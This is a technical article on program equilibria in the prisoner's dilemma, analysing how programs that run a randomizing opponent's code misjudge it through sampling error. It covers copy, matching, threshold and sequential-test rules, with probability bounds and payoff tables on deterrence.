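# Mistaken Retaliation by Programs That Sample a Randomizing Opponent's Code

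## How programs sample an opponent's code, and when retaliation is a mistake

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other player's code, which it can read or run, and then outputs an action. Economists and game theorists first wrote about such games in the 1980s, because exchanging code can make cooperation stable where players who only choose actions have no reason to cooperate. Some programs sample the opponent's code by running it, often several times, and then cooperate about as much as it did in those runs. When the opponent's code uses random numbers, those runs can be unrepresentative, and the sampling program may then punish an opponent that did not deserve it, an error called mistaken retaliation.

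The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates, which gives the other player 3, or defects, which gives the player itself 1. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses the resulting payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
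| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two players who choose actions directly therefore both defect and get 1 each. They can do better in the program game. The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

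Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls this solution fragile and unlikely to occur in practice. An extra space in either program turns cooperation into mutual defection. Later work therefore looked for programs that respond to what the opponent's code does rather than how it is written.

A program can try to predict whether an opponent will cooperate by reading its code, but random numbers make that harder. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, but the models did significantly worse on strategies that use random numbers. Stronger models have appeared since. Part of the gap may also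 come from the test, because the answer key was made by playing each strategy for ten rounds, so it partly depends on chance. For example, a strategy that defects with 10% probability each round will still cooperate in all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349).

### Running the opponent without running forever

The obvious alternative is to run the opponent's program and copy its action. This works if only one player submits such a program, but if both do, the game has no outcome. Player 1's program runs player 2's program, with its own code as the input, and waits for the result. Player 2's program then runs a copy of player 1's program and waits. That copy runs another copy of player 2's program, and so on, so no copy ever returns an action.

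A small amount of unconditional cooperation fixes this. The grounded mirror, which Oesterheld published as the ε-grounded FairBot, goes as follows:

```
grounded mirror (input: the opponent's program)
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program against this program
        do what it did
```

When two grounded mirrors meet, each copy in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another simulation. The chain reaches a k-th simulation with probability (1−ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. It contains (1−ε)/ε simulations on average, or 19 when ε is 0.05. When the last copy cooperates, each earlier copy repeats the move of the copy it simulated, so the two grounded mirrors always cooperate in the real game. A program that always defects gets cooperation from a grounded mirror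 only with probability ε.

An opponent does best against the mirror by always cooperating, as long as ε is below 2/3. Let p be the true probability that the opponent's program cooperates against the mirror. The mirror then cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)p, and the opponent's average payoff is 3[ε + (1−ε)p] + (1−p). Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this payoff by 3(1−ε) − 1 = 2 − 3ε, which is positive when ε is below 2/3. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives the same limit.

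Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a grounded mirror can run its opponent only once, because with two runs each call would start 2−2ε new ones on average and the calls would multiply. A time limit would also end the chain of calls, but it can cause mistaken retaliation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that runs its opponent for at most one second and defects if no answer has arrived. Against a grounded mirror, this program defects whenever the chain runs too long, even though the only cause of the delay is that the ε branch took a long time to come up.

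### Random numbers as an input

The theory of program games treats randomness as part of a program's input. In Cooper and colleagues' definition, the program is deterministic and receives an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program that should defect 10% of the time reads the first number and defects if it is below 0.1. In the basic version of the game, each player's program gets its own independent sequence.

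A sampler is a program that runs its opponent's code n times and bases its action on the results. It has no access to the opponent's random numbers, so it has to supply its own. Suppose it supplies 0.04 to the program just described, and the simulated opponent defects. The real opponent, running the same code, then reads 0.62 from its own sequence and cooperates. The probability that a given simulated run defects and the real one cooperates is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The reverse is equally likely, so the two runs disagree in 18% of games. Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 podcast interview, that a simulation using one player's private random numbers can turn out quite differently from what the opponent actually does.

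Giving both players the same public sequence of random numbers does not entirely remove the problem. The programs that Cooper and colleagues design for that setting delete at least the first number before they pass the sequence on, because otherwise the simulations would never end. The simulated run therefore still starts from a different number than the real one. A sampler that runs code on independent random numbers can learn only the approximate cooperation rate p.

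### Copying, matching and thresholds

A sampler needs a rule for turning its results into an action. Three simple ones cover most of the proposals:

- The copy rule runs the opponent once and does what it did.
- The matching rule runs the opponent n times and cooperates with probability equal to the observed share of cooperation.
- The threshold rule runs the opponent n times and cooperates only if the observed share reaches a fixed level.

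Suppose a program runs its opponent's code ten times and the opponent cooperates in eight of them. The matching rule then cooperates with probability 0.8. A threshold rule set at 0.75 cooperates for certain, and one set at 0.85 defects for certain. The copy rule would have run the code only once and copied the move it saw.

If eight of ten runs end in cooperation, a matching sampler cooperates with probability 8/10, which is equivalent to picking one of the ten runs at random and copying it. In a single game, it therefore cooperates with overall probability p however many runs it makes, just as the copy rule does with one run. The number of runs affects the chance of cooperation only under the threshold rule.

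How many times a sampler can run its opponent's program depends on the opponent. The grounded mirror uses the copy rule because with a second run it might never halt. If the opponent's program does not simulate anyone, the sampler does not face this risk and can run it many times. Oesterheld mentioned 10,000 simulations as a possibility in the interview with Filan.

Thresholds can also cause mistaken retaliation without any sampling error. Oesterheld's 2022 note includes a program designed to avoid cooperating with pushovers. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. A grounded mirror does this with probability 1−ε. If ε is 0.05 and θ is 0.99, the mirror fails the test, so the program defects and the mirror cooperates in return only 5% of the time. The program has the mirror's exact probabilities but still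 punishes it for randomness whose only purpose is to end the chain of simulations.

### Where the rules came from

The threshold rule appeared first, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. The commenter proposed simulating the opponent many times, estimating the probability that it defects, and cooperating if the estimate is below some constant. Someone warned in a reply that a program that begins by running its opponent twice would never finish against a copy of itself. In 2013, in the discussion before a tournament for programs that could read each other's code, another commenter posted MimicBot, which implements the grounded mirror in a few lines of Python.

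Jessica Taylor later proposed NicerBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It gets the opponent's probability from a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that use the device themselves, so it follows the matching rule without sampling error.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a slightly different NicerBot, which cooperates with probability ε more than it expects from its opponent, and argues that it is not a best response to itself. Two such programs raise each other's cooperation until both always cooperate. But a player who switched to cooperating with probability 1−ε would still face an opponent that always cooperates, and would gain an extra ε from its occasional defections. The version that only mixes in some unconditional cooperation avoids this problem for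 small ε, because any drop in the opponent's cooperation still lowers its own. The post's replacement copies a single sampled prediction of the opponent's move, so it never cooperates more often than its opponent.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium*, published online in 2018 and in the 2019 volume of *Theory and Decision*, formally analyzes the grounded mirror. It compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat can fall into long runs of retaliation when a player makes a wrong move by accident. The article also shows how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs for a single game, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

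### What makes a retaliation mistaken

Suppose a sampler runs its opponent's code, gets a defection or too many of them, and defects in response. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the retaliation was meant to punish.

One might call retaliation mistaken if the opponent's actual move is cooperation. Suppose a sampler uses the copy rule against an opponent that defects at random 10% of the time. The sampler defects in 10% of games, and the opponent actually cooperates in nine out of ten of those, because its real run uses independent random numbers. More simulations would not change that proportion, since the real opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the simulations showed. By this measure, most punishment of a mostly cooperative opponent is mistaken, and a sampler can avoid this only by not punishing such opponents.

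The sampler might instead punish a low cooperation rate, which requires a standard for what counts as low. Suppose its author wants it to cooperate with any program that cooperates at least 85% of the time. The 90% cooperator meets that standard, but ten runs of it can easily produce only eight cooperations, and a sampler that defects whenever the observed rate is below 85% would then defect by mistake. More runs can make this estimation error rarer.

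It is much less clear where the standard should come from. Oesterheld told Filan that game theory has no settled answer to how strongly to punish an opponent for defecting 5% of the time. Against a program that always cooperates, those defections raise the defector's average payoff by 0.05 per game and lower the other player's by 0.15. These figures are the same whether the author included the defections for profit or the program malfunctions in 5% of its runs, and a sampler that only counts moves cannot distinguish the two cases.

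Finally, the opponent may have defected for a good reason. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player example. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave them alone, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Suppose player 1's program picks one of the others at random to simulate, and the simulated player 2 defects. Player 2's program may always defect, or it may have simulated player 3's program, seen it defect, and defected to punish it. In the second case, if both also defect in the real game, taking 3 from player 2 leaves it with 5 and raises player 3 to 11, even though player 3's defection prompted player 2's.

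These ways of judging can give different results for the same event. When a sampler punishes the 90% cooperator after an unlucky set of runs, the opponent does defect in one game out of ten, and in that game the punishment is right about the move but wrong about the rate. An opponent that cooperates 30% of the time falls far short of an 85% standard, so punishing it is right about the rate, but in three games out of ten the sampler punishes it while it is cooperating. If an opponent defects because its own run of the sampler's code returned a defection, punishing it seems right by both move and rate, although the fault began in the sampler's code.

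Running the opponent's code more times gives a better estimate of how often it defects, but doesn't show why. The more elaborate programs that Cooper and colleagues build can inspect the whole simulated history, including whether player 2 defected only after player 3 did. Even this explains only what happened in the simulation. Oesterheld told Filan that without shared random numbers, the history is "complete fiction". The real player 2 ran its own simulations with its own random numbers, and everyone may have cooperated in those.

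## Calculation: how sampling error turns into retaliation

Suppose an opponent's program cooperates with a fixed probability p and never runs the sampler's code. The sampler can then run the opponent's program any number of times. The runs are independent of each other and of the opponent's move in the real game, so the number of cooperations in n runs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The observed share of cooperation usually differs slightly from p. How much mistaken retaliation this causes depends on the sampler's rule.

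### Proportional responses

The matching rule cooperates with overall probability p however many runs it makes, as the copy rule does with one. If X is the number of cooperations in n runs, each run adds p to its expected value, so

E[X/n] = np/n = p.

The proof holds whether or not the runs are independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

Against a 90% cooperator, both rules lead to the following probabilities, because the opponent's real move is independent of the sample:

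| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampler cooperates** | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| **Sampler defects** | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The share of punishments that hit a cooperating opponent is always p, here 0.09/0.10 = 90%. A more cooperative opponent receives fewer punishments, but a smaller share of them coincide with an actual defection.

In the standard game, both players average 2.8 under these rules (3 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.01). If the sampler always cooperated instead, the opponent would average 3.1 and the sampler 2.7. Retaliation therefore lowers the opponent's average payoff by 0.3 per game and raises the sampler's by 0.1.

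More runs can't make these punishments better targeted, because the runs only give information about the opponent's probabilities. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors at random. A player who can predict the robot's next move wins every game, but learning only that the robot chooses each move with probability 1/3 gives the player no advantage.

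Extra runs do matter if the sampler bases several games on one sample. Suppose it plays ten games against the 90% cooperator. With a single run, it has a 10% chance of defecting in all ten games and otherwise cooperates in all ten. With 1,000 runs, the observed share of cooperation will nearly always be between 0.87 and 0.93, and the sampler will defect in about one game out of ten. The average amount of punishment is the same in both cases, but it varies much less with 1,000 runs.

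### Requiring every run to cooperate

A programmer who wants to reward only programs that never defect might have the sampler cooperate only if the opponent cooperates in all n runs. This is a threshold rule with the threshold at 1. If the opponent cooperates with probability p in each run, the sampler punishes it with probability 1 − pⁿ, which rises with every additional run.

Against an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time, the rule punishes in 1% of games with one run, 9.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With 69 or more runs, punishment is more likely than not. At 100 runs, the opponent's average payoff in the standard game is 1.11 (3 × 0.366 + 0.01), compared with 2.98 if the sampler runs it once and copies the result.

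With 100 runs instead of one, the sampler can fairly reliably tell a 99% cooperator from a 90% cooperator. But the rule uses almost none of that information, because it only checks whether any run produced a defection. An opponent has to cooperate about 99.99% of the time to keep its risk of punishment below 1% over 100 runs.

Tolerating a few defections prevents most of the mistaken retaliation. If the sampler still makes 100 runs but accepts up to three defections, then in 1.8% of games it punishes an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time. If it accepts up to four, it does so in 0.34% of games.

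### A threshold at the opponent's own rate

One possible threshold is the cooperation rate expected of a well-behaved opponent. If such opponents cooperate 95% of the time, the sampler would cooperate whenever it observes cooperation in at least 95% of its samples. The table gives the exact probability that a sampler using each rule punishes an opponent whose true cooperation rate is 95%.

| Runs | Matching rule | All runs must cooperate | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.85 |
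|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 40% | 8.6% |
| 40 | 5% | 87% | 32% | 0.34% |
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% | 38% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 5% | about 100% | 46% | about 0 |

With the threshold at 0.95, the error rate approaches one half as n grows. The typical distance between the observed share and the true rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but under this rule even a tiny shortfall triggers retaliation, and in a large sample the observed share is about as likely to fall below the true rate as above it. In small samples, the share has a noticeable probability of being exactly 0.95, in which case the sampler cooperates, so the error rate is somewhat below one half.

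If the author overestimates the opponent's cooperation rate, more runs make mistaken punishment more likely. With a threshold of 0.96, the sampler punishes the 95% cooperator in 56% of games after 100 runs and 92% after 1,000. These punishments are mistakes if the author meant to spare ordinary 95% cooperators, although one could argue that they aren't, because the opponent really does fall below the threshold.

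More runs eventually reduce mistaken punishment only in the last column, where the true rate is above the threshold by a tolerance margin m of 0.10. Even with this margin, ten runs produce more mistaken punishment than one, because the sampler punishes if it sees two or more defections in ten runs, which happens fairly often with a 95% cooperator.

### How many runs a margin needs

*Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1963, reprinted 1994) proves a bound that can be used to calculate the sample size needed for a given margin. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) gives a form for trials with two outcomes. If an outcome has true probability p, the probability that its observed share in n trials is at or below p − m, where m is the margin, is at most exp(−2nm²).

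Let α be the rate of mistaken punishment that the sampler's author is willing to accept. The bound has to be no larger than α:

exp(−2nm²) ≤ α

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2m²).

For α = 0.01 and m = 0.1, this is 4.605/0.02 = 230.3, so 231 runs are enough. Halving the margin to 0.05 quadruples the requirement to 922. The formula gives these sample sizes for other combinations:

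| Margin | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 38 | 58 | 87 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 231 | 346 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 922 | 1,382 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 23,026 | 34,539 |

Lowering the error rate takes far fewer extra simulations than narrowing the margin. Going from one mistake in 100 to one in 1,000 takes 50% more simulations, whereas cutting the margin to a tenth takes 100 times as many. The 10,000 simulations that Oesterheld mentioned as a possibility would support a margin of about 0.015 at α = 0.01.

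The formula doesn't depend on p, so a sampler can use it even when its opponent's rate is unknown, but the runs must be independent. Cooper and colleagues show that an opponent that can perfectly correlate its simulated moves can defect with probability q and be detected with probability at most q, however many of those moves the other program samples.

### A sharper bound and the exact figures

Hoeffding's formula overstates the number of runs needed against highly cooperative opponents. Their results vary less than those of an opponent that cooperates half the time, and a bound that uses this fact is much tighter. Let r be the threshold, and define

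D = r ln(r/p) + (1−r) ln((1−r)/(1−p)).

This quantity is the relative entropy, which measures how easy it is to tell a rate of r from a rate of p using data. An opponent with rate p produces an observed share of r or less with probability at most exp(−nD).

The proof compares an opponent that cooperates at rate p with one that cooperates at a lower rate r. For example, a particular sequence of 17 cooperations and three defections is about 4.1 times as likely to come from an 85% cooperator as from a 95% cooperator, since (0.85/0.95)¹⁷ × (0.15/0.05)³ ≈ 4.08. In general, any sequence of n moves in which the share of cooperations is r or less is at least exp(nD) times as likely under rate r as under rate p. Such sequences have total probability at most 1 under rate r, so they have total probability at most exp(−nD) under rate p. *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications* (Mulzer, 2018)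 includes a version of this argument.

For p = 0.95 and r = 0.85, D is 0.85 × (−0.1112) + 0.15 × 1.0986 = 0.0703. To keep exp(−nD) at or below 0.01, n must be at least 4.605/0.0703, or 66 runs. Hoeffding's formula gave 231 for the same margin. Raising the threshold r to 0.90 increases the 66 runs to 223 and Hoeffding's 231 to 922.

Hoeffding's bound also follows from this one. D and its slope in r are both zero at r = p. Its second derivative is 1/(r(1−r)), which has a minimum of 4 at r = 0.5. Integrating twice over a distance m gives D ≥ 2m². Hoeffding's formula in effect uses the variability of a fair coin for every opponent, so the sharper bound saves very few runs against opponents close to that. Against an opponent with p = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, the sharper bound requires 226 runs. Gerbessiotis notes that Hoeffding's strongest theorem, applied to trials with two outcomes, is the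 same as Chernoff's bound from 1952, which is why people use both names for it.

Even 66 runs is more than necessary. The exact binomial probability that a 95% cooperator defects at least ten times in 66 runs, which puts its observed cooperation rate below 0.85, is 0.16%, about a sixth of the 1% allowed. Such a gap is normal for Chernoff's bound, which has the right exponential rate of decay but can exceed the true probability by an arbitrarily large factor, according to *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (2022).

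By exact calculation, the rate of mistaken punishment is 0.63% with 34 runs but 1.2% with 39. With 34 runs, the sampler can tolerate five defections, because 29/34 is just above 0.85. With 39 runs it can still tolerate only five, because a sixth would leave 33/39, just below 0.85, and the opponent has five more chances to defect. At 40 runs a sixth defection becomes acceptable and the error rate drops to 0.34%. It stays below 1% for all larger numbers of runs.

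These jumps are larger in small samples. Going from 13 runs to 14 cuts mistaken punishment of the 95% cooperator from 13.5% to 3.0%. An author who can do only a few runs should therefore first choose how many defections to tolerate, then use the smallest n at which the threshold allows that many.

### Catching the less cooperative opponent as well

So far, the calculations have only limited mistaken punishment, which a sampler could eliminate by never punishing anyone. The threshold also has to be high enough that the sampler punishes the programs its author wants to punish. The 66-run rule with a threshold of 0.85 does this badly for an opponent whose true cooperation rate is 0.85, cooperating with it in 46% of games.

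Suppose, then, that the sampler should cooperate with a 95% cooperator and punish an 85% cooperator, with at most a 5% chance of error in each case. Manufacturers face the same problem when they inspect a sample from a batch to decide whether to accept the whole batch. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the standard error rates as 5% for rejecting a good batch and 10% for accepting a bad one. Either rate can be set lower if that kind of mistake is especially serious.

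Hoeffding's formula can bound both errors if the threshold is 0.90, halfway between the two rates. The margin is then 0.05 on each side, which requires 600 runs according to the table above. The relative-entropy bound requires about 200 runs, with the threshold at 0.908, where it is equally strong on both sides.

The usual shortcut in industrial statistics is to approximate the binomial distribution by a normal distribution, which is also how NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, derives its formula. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, and more than 1.645 above it 5% of the time. The standard deviation of a single run is √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.218 for the 95% cooperator and √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.357 for the 85% cooperator. The two error margins have to fit into the gap of 0.10 between the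 rates:

1.645 × (0.218 + 0.357)/√n ≤ 0.10

This gives n ≥ 89.5, or 90 runs.

The exact answer is slightly higher, since keeping both errors within 5% takes at least 93 runs. With up to eight defections tolerated, the sampler then wrongly punishes the 95% cooperator in 4.3% of games and wrongly cooperates with the 85% cooperator in just under 5%. With 90 runs and the same threshold, these errors are 3.6% and 6.3%, and tolerating only seven defections changes them to 8.1% and 3.1%. If the author accepts the industrial standard of 10% for wrongful cooperation, 77 runs with seven tolerated defections are enough.

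The 93-run rule cooperates if it sees at least 85 cooperations (91.4%). This cutoff is closer to 95% than to 85% because the 85% cooperator's results vary more, so the cutoff has to be further from 85% to achieve the same error rate.

### Stopping early

A fixed sample is often larger than necessary. If the first 40 runs all end in cooperation, for example, the sampler could stop, because an opponent that cooperates 85% of the time would be very unlikely to produce that result.

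The sampler can't apply the threshold after every run, however. If it punishes as soon as the observed share of cooperation drops below 0.85, a single defection in the first six runs triggers punishment, because the share at that point is at most 5/6. A 95% cooperator defects at least once in six runs 26.5% of the time, so this sampler makes far more mistakes than one that waits for all 93 runs.

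Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives a method that allows repeated checking. After each run, the sampler computes how many times more likely the results are under one rate than under the other, and it stops when this ratio is large enough in either direction. The course notes *Sequential Acceptance Testing* give Wald's limits in terms of the two error rates. When both error rates are 5%, the sampler stops once the results are at least 19 times (0.95/0.05) as likely under one rate as under the other.

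It is easier to keep track of the logarithm of the ratio, which works like a score:

- The score starts at 0.
- Each cooperation adds ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.111.
- Each defection subtracts ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.099.
- The sampler cooperates when the score reaches ln 19 = 2.944 and defects when it reaches −2.944.

If the opponent cooperates in each of the first 27 runs, the test ends in its favor. Each defection cancels out about ten cooperations, so an opponent that defects once needs 37 cooperations in total, and one that defects twice needs 47. Three defections within the first six runs lead to punishment, as do four within the first 17.

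The limits control the errors for the same reason that the relative-entropy bound works. The 85% cooperator is at least 19 times as likely as the 95% cooperator to produce any given series of results that ends in punishment. The 95% cooperator therefore triggers punishment with probability at most 1/19, or 5.3%, however often the sampler checks. The actual probability is lower, about 3.5%, because the score usually overshoots the limit instead of landing on it. The sampler wrongly cooperates with the 85% cooperator about 4.8% of the time.

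The average length of the test is approximately the average final score divided by the average change in score per run. Against a 95% cooperator, the score rises by an average of 0.95 × 0.111 − 0.05 × 1.099 = 0.051 per run. If the test ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, the average final score is 0.9 × 2.944 = 2.65, which gives about 52 runs. An exact calculation, which includes the distance by which the score passes the limits, gives about 55. Against an 85% cooperator, the two methods give 38 and 43.

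On average, the sequential test thus needs little more than half the 93 runs of the fixed sample, and its error rates are slightly lower. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at either of the two cooperation rates. But in about one game in ten against the 95% cooperator, the test is still undecided after 93 runs. A sampler with a strict time limit has to stop and decide anyway, which changes the error rates.

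The test is also less effective against opponents between the two rates. At a true rate of about 0.908, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall. The test then lasts about 71 runs by Wald's approximation and ends in punishment about half the time. In the trust game that Kovařík and colleagues analyze, a robot's owner who expects the other player to learn the robot's cooperation rate lowers that rate to the minimum that still earns trust. A sampler whose threshold is known may therefore well meet opponents with rates close to that threshold.

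## Calculation: how much tolerance still deters deliberate defection

So far the opponent has had a fixed cooperation rate. An author who can read the sampler's code, however, can choose whichever rate pays best against it, and a rule that forgives accidental defections may forgive deliberate ones too. Let q be the opponent's defection rate (q = 1 − p), and let w be the overall probability that the sampler defects in response. In the standard game, defecting adds 1 to the opponent's payoff and the sampler's cooperation adds 3, so the opponent averages

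3(1 − w) + q = 3 + q − 3w.

Deliberate defection pays whenever w is less than q/3.

### Forgiving a share of defections

Under the copy rule, w equals q and the opponent averages 3 − 2q. It gets 3 if it never defects, 2.8 if it defects 10% of the time and 1 if it always defects, so defecting always lowers its average. But the rule is three times as harsh as it needs to be, since each defection gains the opponent 1 and loses it an average of 3 through retaliation.

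A forgiving program answers an observed defection with defection only with probability s, the punishment share, much as generous tit for tat does in repeated games. Then w = sq, and the opponent averages

3 + q(1 − 3s).

If s is above 1/3, the opponent does best by never defecting. At exactly 1/3, its expected payoff is 3 whatever it does, and below 1/3 it does best by always defecting. If the forgiving program sees k defections in n runs of its opponent and punishes with probability sk/n, the overall probability of punishment is still sq, whatever n is.

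| Punishment share | Punishes a 95% cooperator | 95% cooperator's payoff | Constant defector's payoff | Sampler's payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy rule) | 5% | 2.90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.975 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 2.99 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 3.005 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

With s = 0.4, the sampler is less than half as likely as the copy rule to punish a program that slips 5% of the time, and programs still gain nothing by defecting deliberately. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that a very forgiving sampler does badly against opponents that defect constantly because their authors made a mistake or don't care about the payoff.

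The grounded mirror cooperates with probability ε without running its opponent, so it already tolerates some defection. If it also retaliates against an observed defection only with probability s, deterrence requires (1−ε)s ≥ 1/3. For ε = 0.05, s must be at least 0.351. With s = 1, the condition reduces to the earlier limit, ε ≤ 2/3.

The theory of repeated games gives the same threshold for s. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study a game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. The standard game is this one with c = 1, b = 3 and 1 added to every payoff. Consider a strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move and always answers cooperation with cooperation. It can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium only if it cooperates after a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. Here that limit is 2/3, so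 s must be at least 1/3.

Other games allow less forgiveness. In the three-player game from Cooper and colleagues in which player 1 can move money between the other two, player 2 gains 5 by defecting. Player 1 can respond by taking 3 from player 2, and player 3 can respond by defecting, which costs player 2 another 3. If player 2 defects with probability q, the paper's programs let each of the other players catch a defection with probability at least q(1−ε). Player 2's net gain is therefore at most 5q − 6q(1−ε), which is negative when ε is below 1/6. Even with ε close to zero, the other players would have to punish at least 5/6 of defections to deter player 2.

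In both games the gain and the expected punishment are proportional to q, so a rule that deters frequent defection also deters rare defection. This no longer holds when a punishment works only if two players carry it out together. Without shared random numbers, their simulations are independent, so if each sees a defection with probability q, both see one with probability q², which is 0.25% when q is 5%. The expected punishment is then proportional to q², and it can't cancel a gain proportional to q when q is small. Oesterheld told Filan that low-probability defections are especially hard to punish for this kind of reason.

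### What a tolerance margin gives away

Now suppose the sampler expects full cooperation but uses a threshold rule, cooperating whenever the observed defection rate is at most a tolerance margin m. With unlimited samples, it measures q exactly. The opponent then defects at rate m, the sampler always cooperates, and the payoffs are 3 + m for the opponent and 3 − 3m for the sampler. A margin of 0.2 gives 3.2 and 2.4.

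With a limited number of runs, the opponent can't safely use the whole margin. Suppose the sampler does 20 runs and tolerates up to four defections, which is also a margin of 0.2. An opponent that defected 20% of the time would produce five or more defections in 37% of samples and would average only 2.09. Its best rate solves

1 = 3 × 20 × C(19,4) × q⁴(1−q)¹⁵,

where the right-hand side is the extra expected punishment from a small increase in q, and C(19,4) = 3,876 is the number of ways to choose four runs out of 19. The solution is q = 0.057. At that rate the sampler punishes in 0.44% of games, which costs the opponent 0.013, so its net gain is only 0.043. Above a rate of about 9.1%, it would do worse than if it always cooperated.

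The next table keeps the margin at 0.2 and varies the number of runs.

| Runs | Defections tolerated | Opponent's best defection rate | Opponent's payoff | Sampler's payoff | Punishes a 95% cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.8% | 3.01 | 2.95 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.7% | 3.04 | 2.83 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 20 | 11.2% | 3.10 | 2.67 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 16.4% | 3.16 | 2.51 | about 0 |
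| Unlimited | 20% | 20% | 3.20 | 2.40 | 0 |

More runs protect a program that defects by accident, but they also make it safer to defect on purpose. When the sampler measures the defection rate accurately, the opponent can keep its rate just below the threshold with little risk of retaliation. With only a few runs, the measured rate can exceed the threshold by chance, and much of the deterrence comes from that risk.

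Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, prove a general version of this. In their model, a leader commits to a randomized strategy, and a follower sees N random moves from it and responds to the observed frequencies. If the follower knew the strategy exactly, the leader's best choice would often be right at the point where the follower is about to switch to a response that is worse for the leader. With a finite sample, the observed frequencies fall on the wrong side of that point about half the time. In one of their examples, this reduces the leader's payoff from 1/2 to 0. More observations don't help if the leader stays at the switching point, but the leader can recover most of the loss by moving slightly to the side where the follower gives the better response. The remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors.

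A narrower margin reduces the exploitation. The 93-run rule from the previous section tolerates eight defections in order to cooperate with opponents that cooperate 95% of the time. The opponent does best against this rule by defecting 2.9% of the time, for a gain of 0.024. An opponent that defects 5% of the time averages 2.92, so it would do better to defect less if it could.

### Why proportional forgiveness does better

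To deter every defection rate, a rule needs w ≥ q/3 at every q, so no sampler can remove the profit from deliberate defection without sometimes punishing accidental defectors. Any rule that fully deters must punish a 95% cooperator in at least 1.67% of games, however many runs it makes. A forgiving program with s = 1/3 punishes at exactly the minimum of q/3 for every q, and one with s = 0.4 punishes only slightly more.

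A threshold rule with a margin punishes too little at low defection rates and far too much at high ones. With 20 runs and four tolerated defections, it punishes an opponent that defects 5% of the time in 0.26% of cases, but it would need to punish in 1.67% to remove the profit from defecting. It punishes an opponent that defects 20% of the time in 37% of cases, when 6.7% would be enough. If the opponent's defections are accidents, some of that 37% is mistaken retaliation.

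Any threshold that tolerates one defection leaves some rate of defection profitable. When that rate, q, is very small, samples with one defection are much more common than samples with two or more. The sampler ignores single defections, so the expected punishment is at most proportional to q², while the opponent's gain is proportional to q. A threshold that tolerates no defections does deter, but if the sampler runs the opponent's code ten times, it punishes a 95% cooperator in 40% of games.

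Glynatsi and colleagues give a condition for repeated games that shows how to avoid both problems. They consider strategies that count the opponent's defections in the last n rounds. To sustain full cooperation, such a strategy must cooperate for certain after n rounds of cooperation, and after k defections it may cooperate with probability at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b).

In the standard game with n = 20, each defection in memory must lower the probability of cooperation by at least 1/60. After four defections, for example, the strategy must defect with probability at least 1/15. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that this deters even opponents that use more complicated strategies or longer memories. They also simulated evolving populations with memories of up to three rounds, and the strategies that resisted the most mutants satisfied the corresponding limits.

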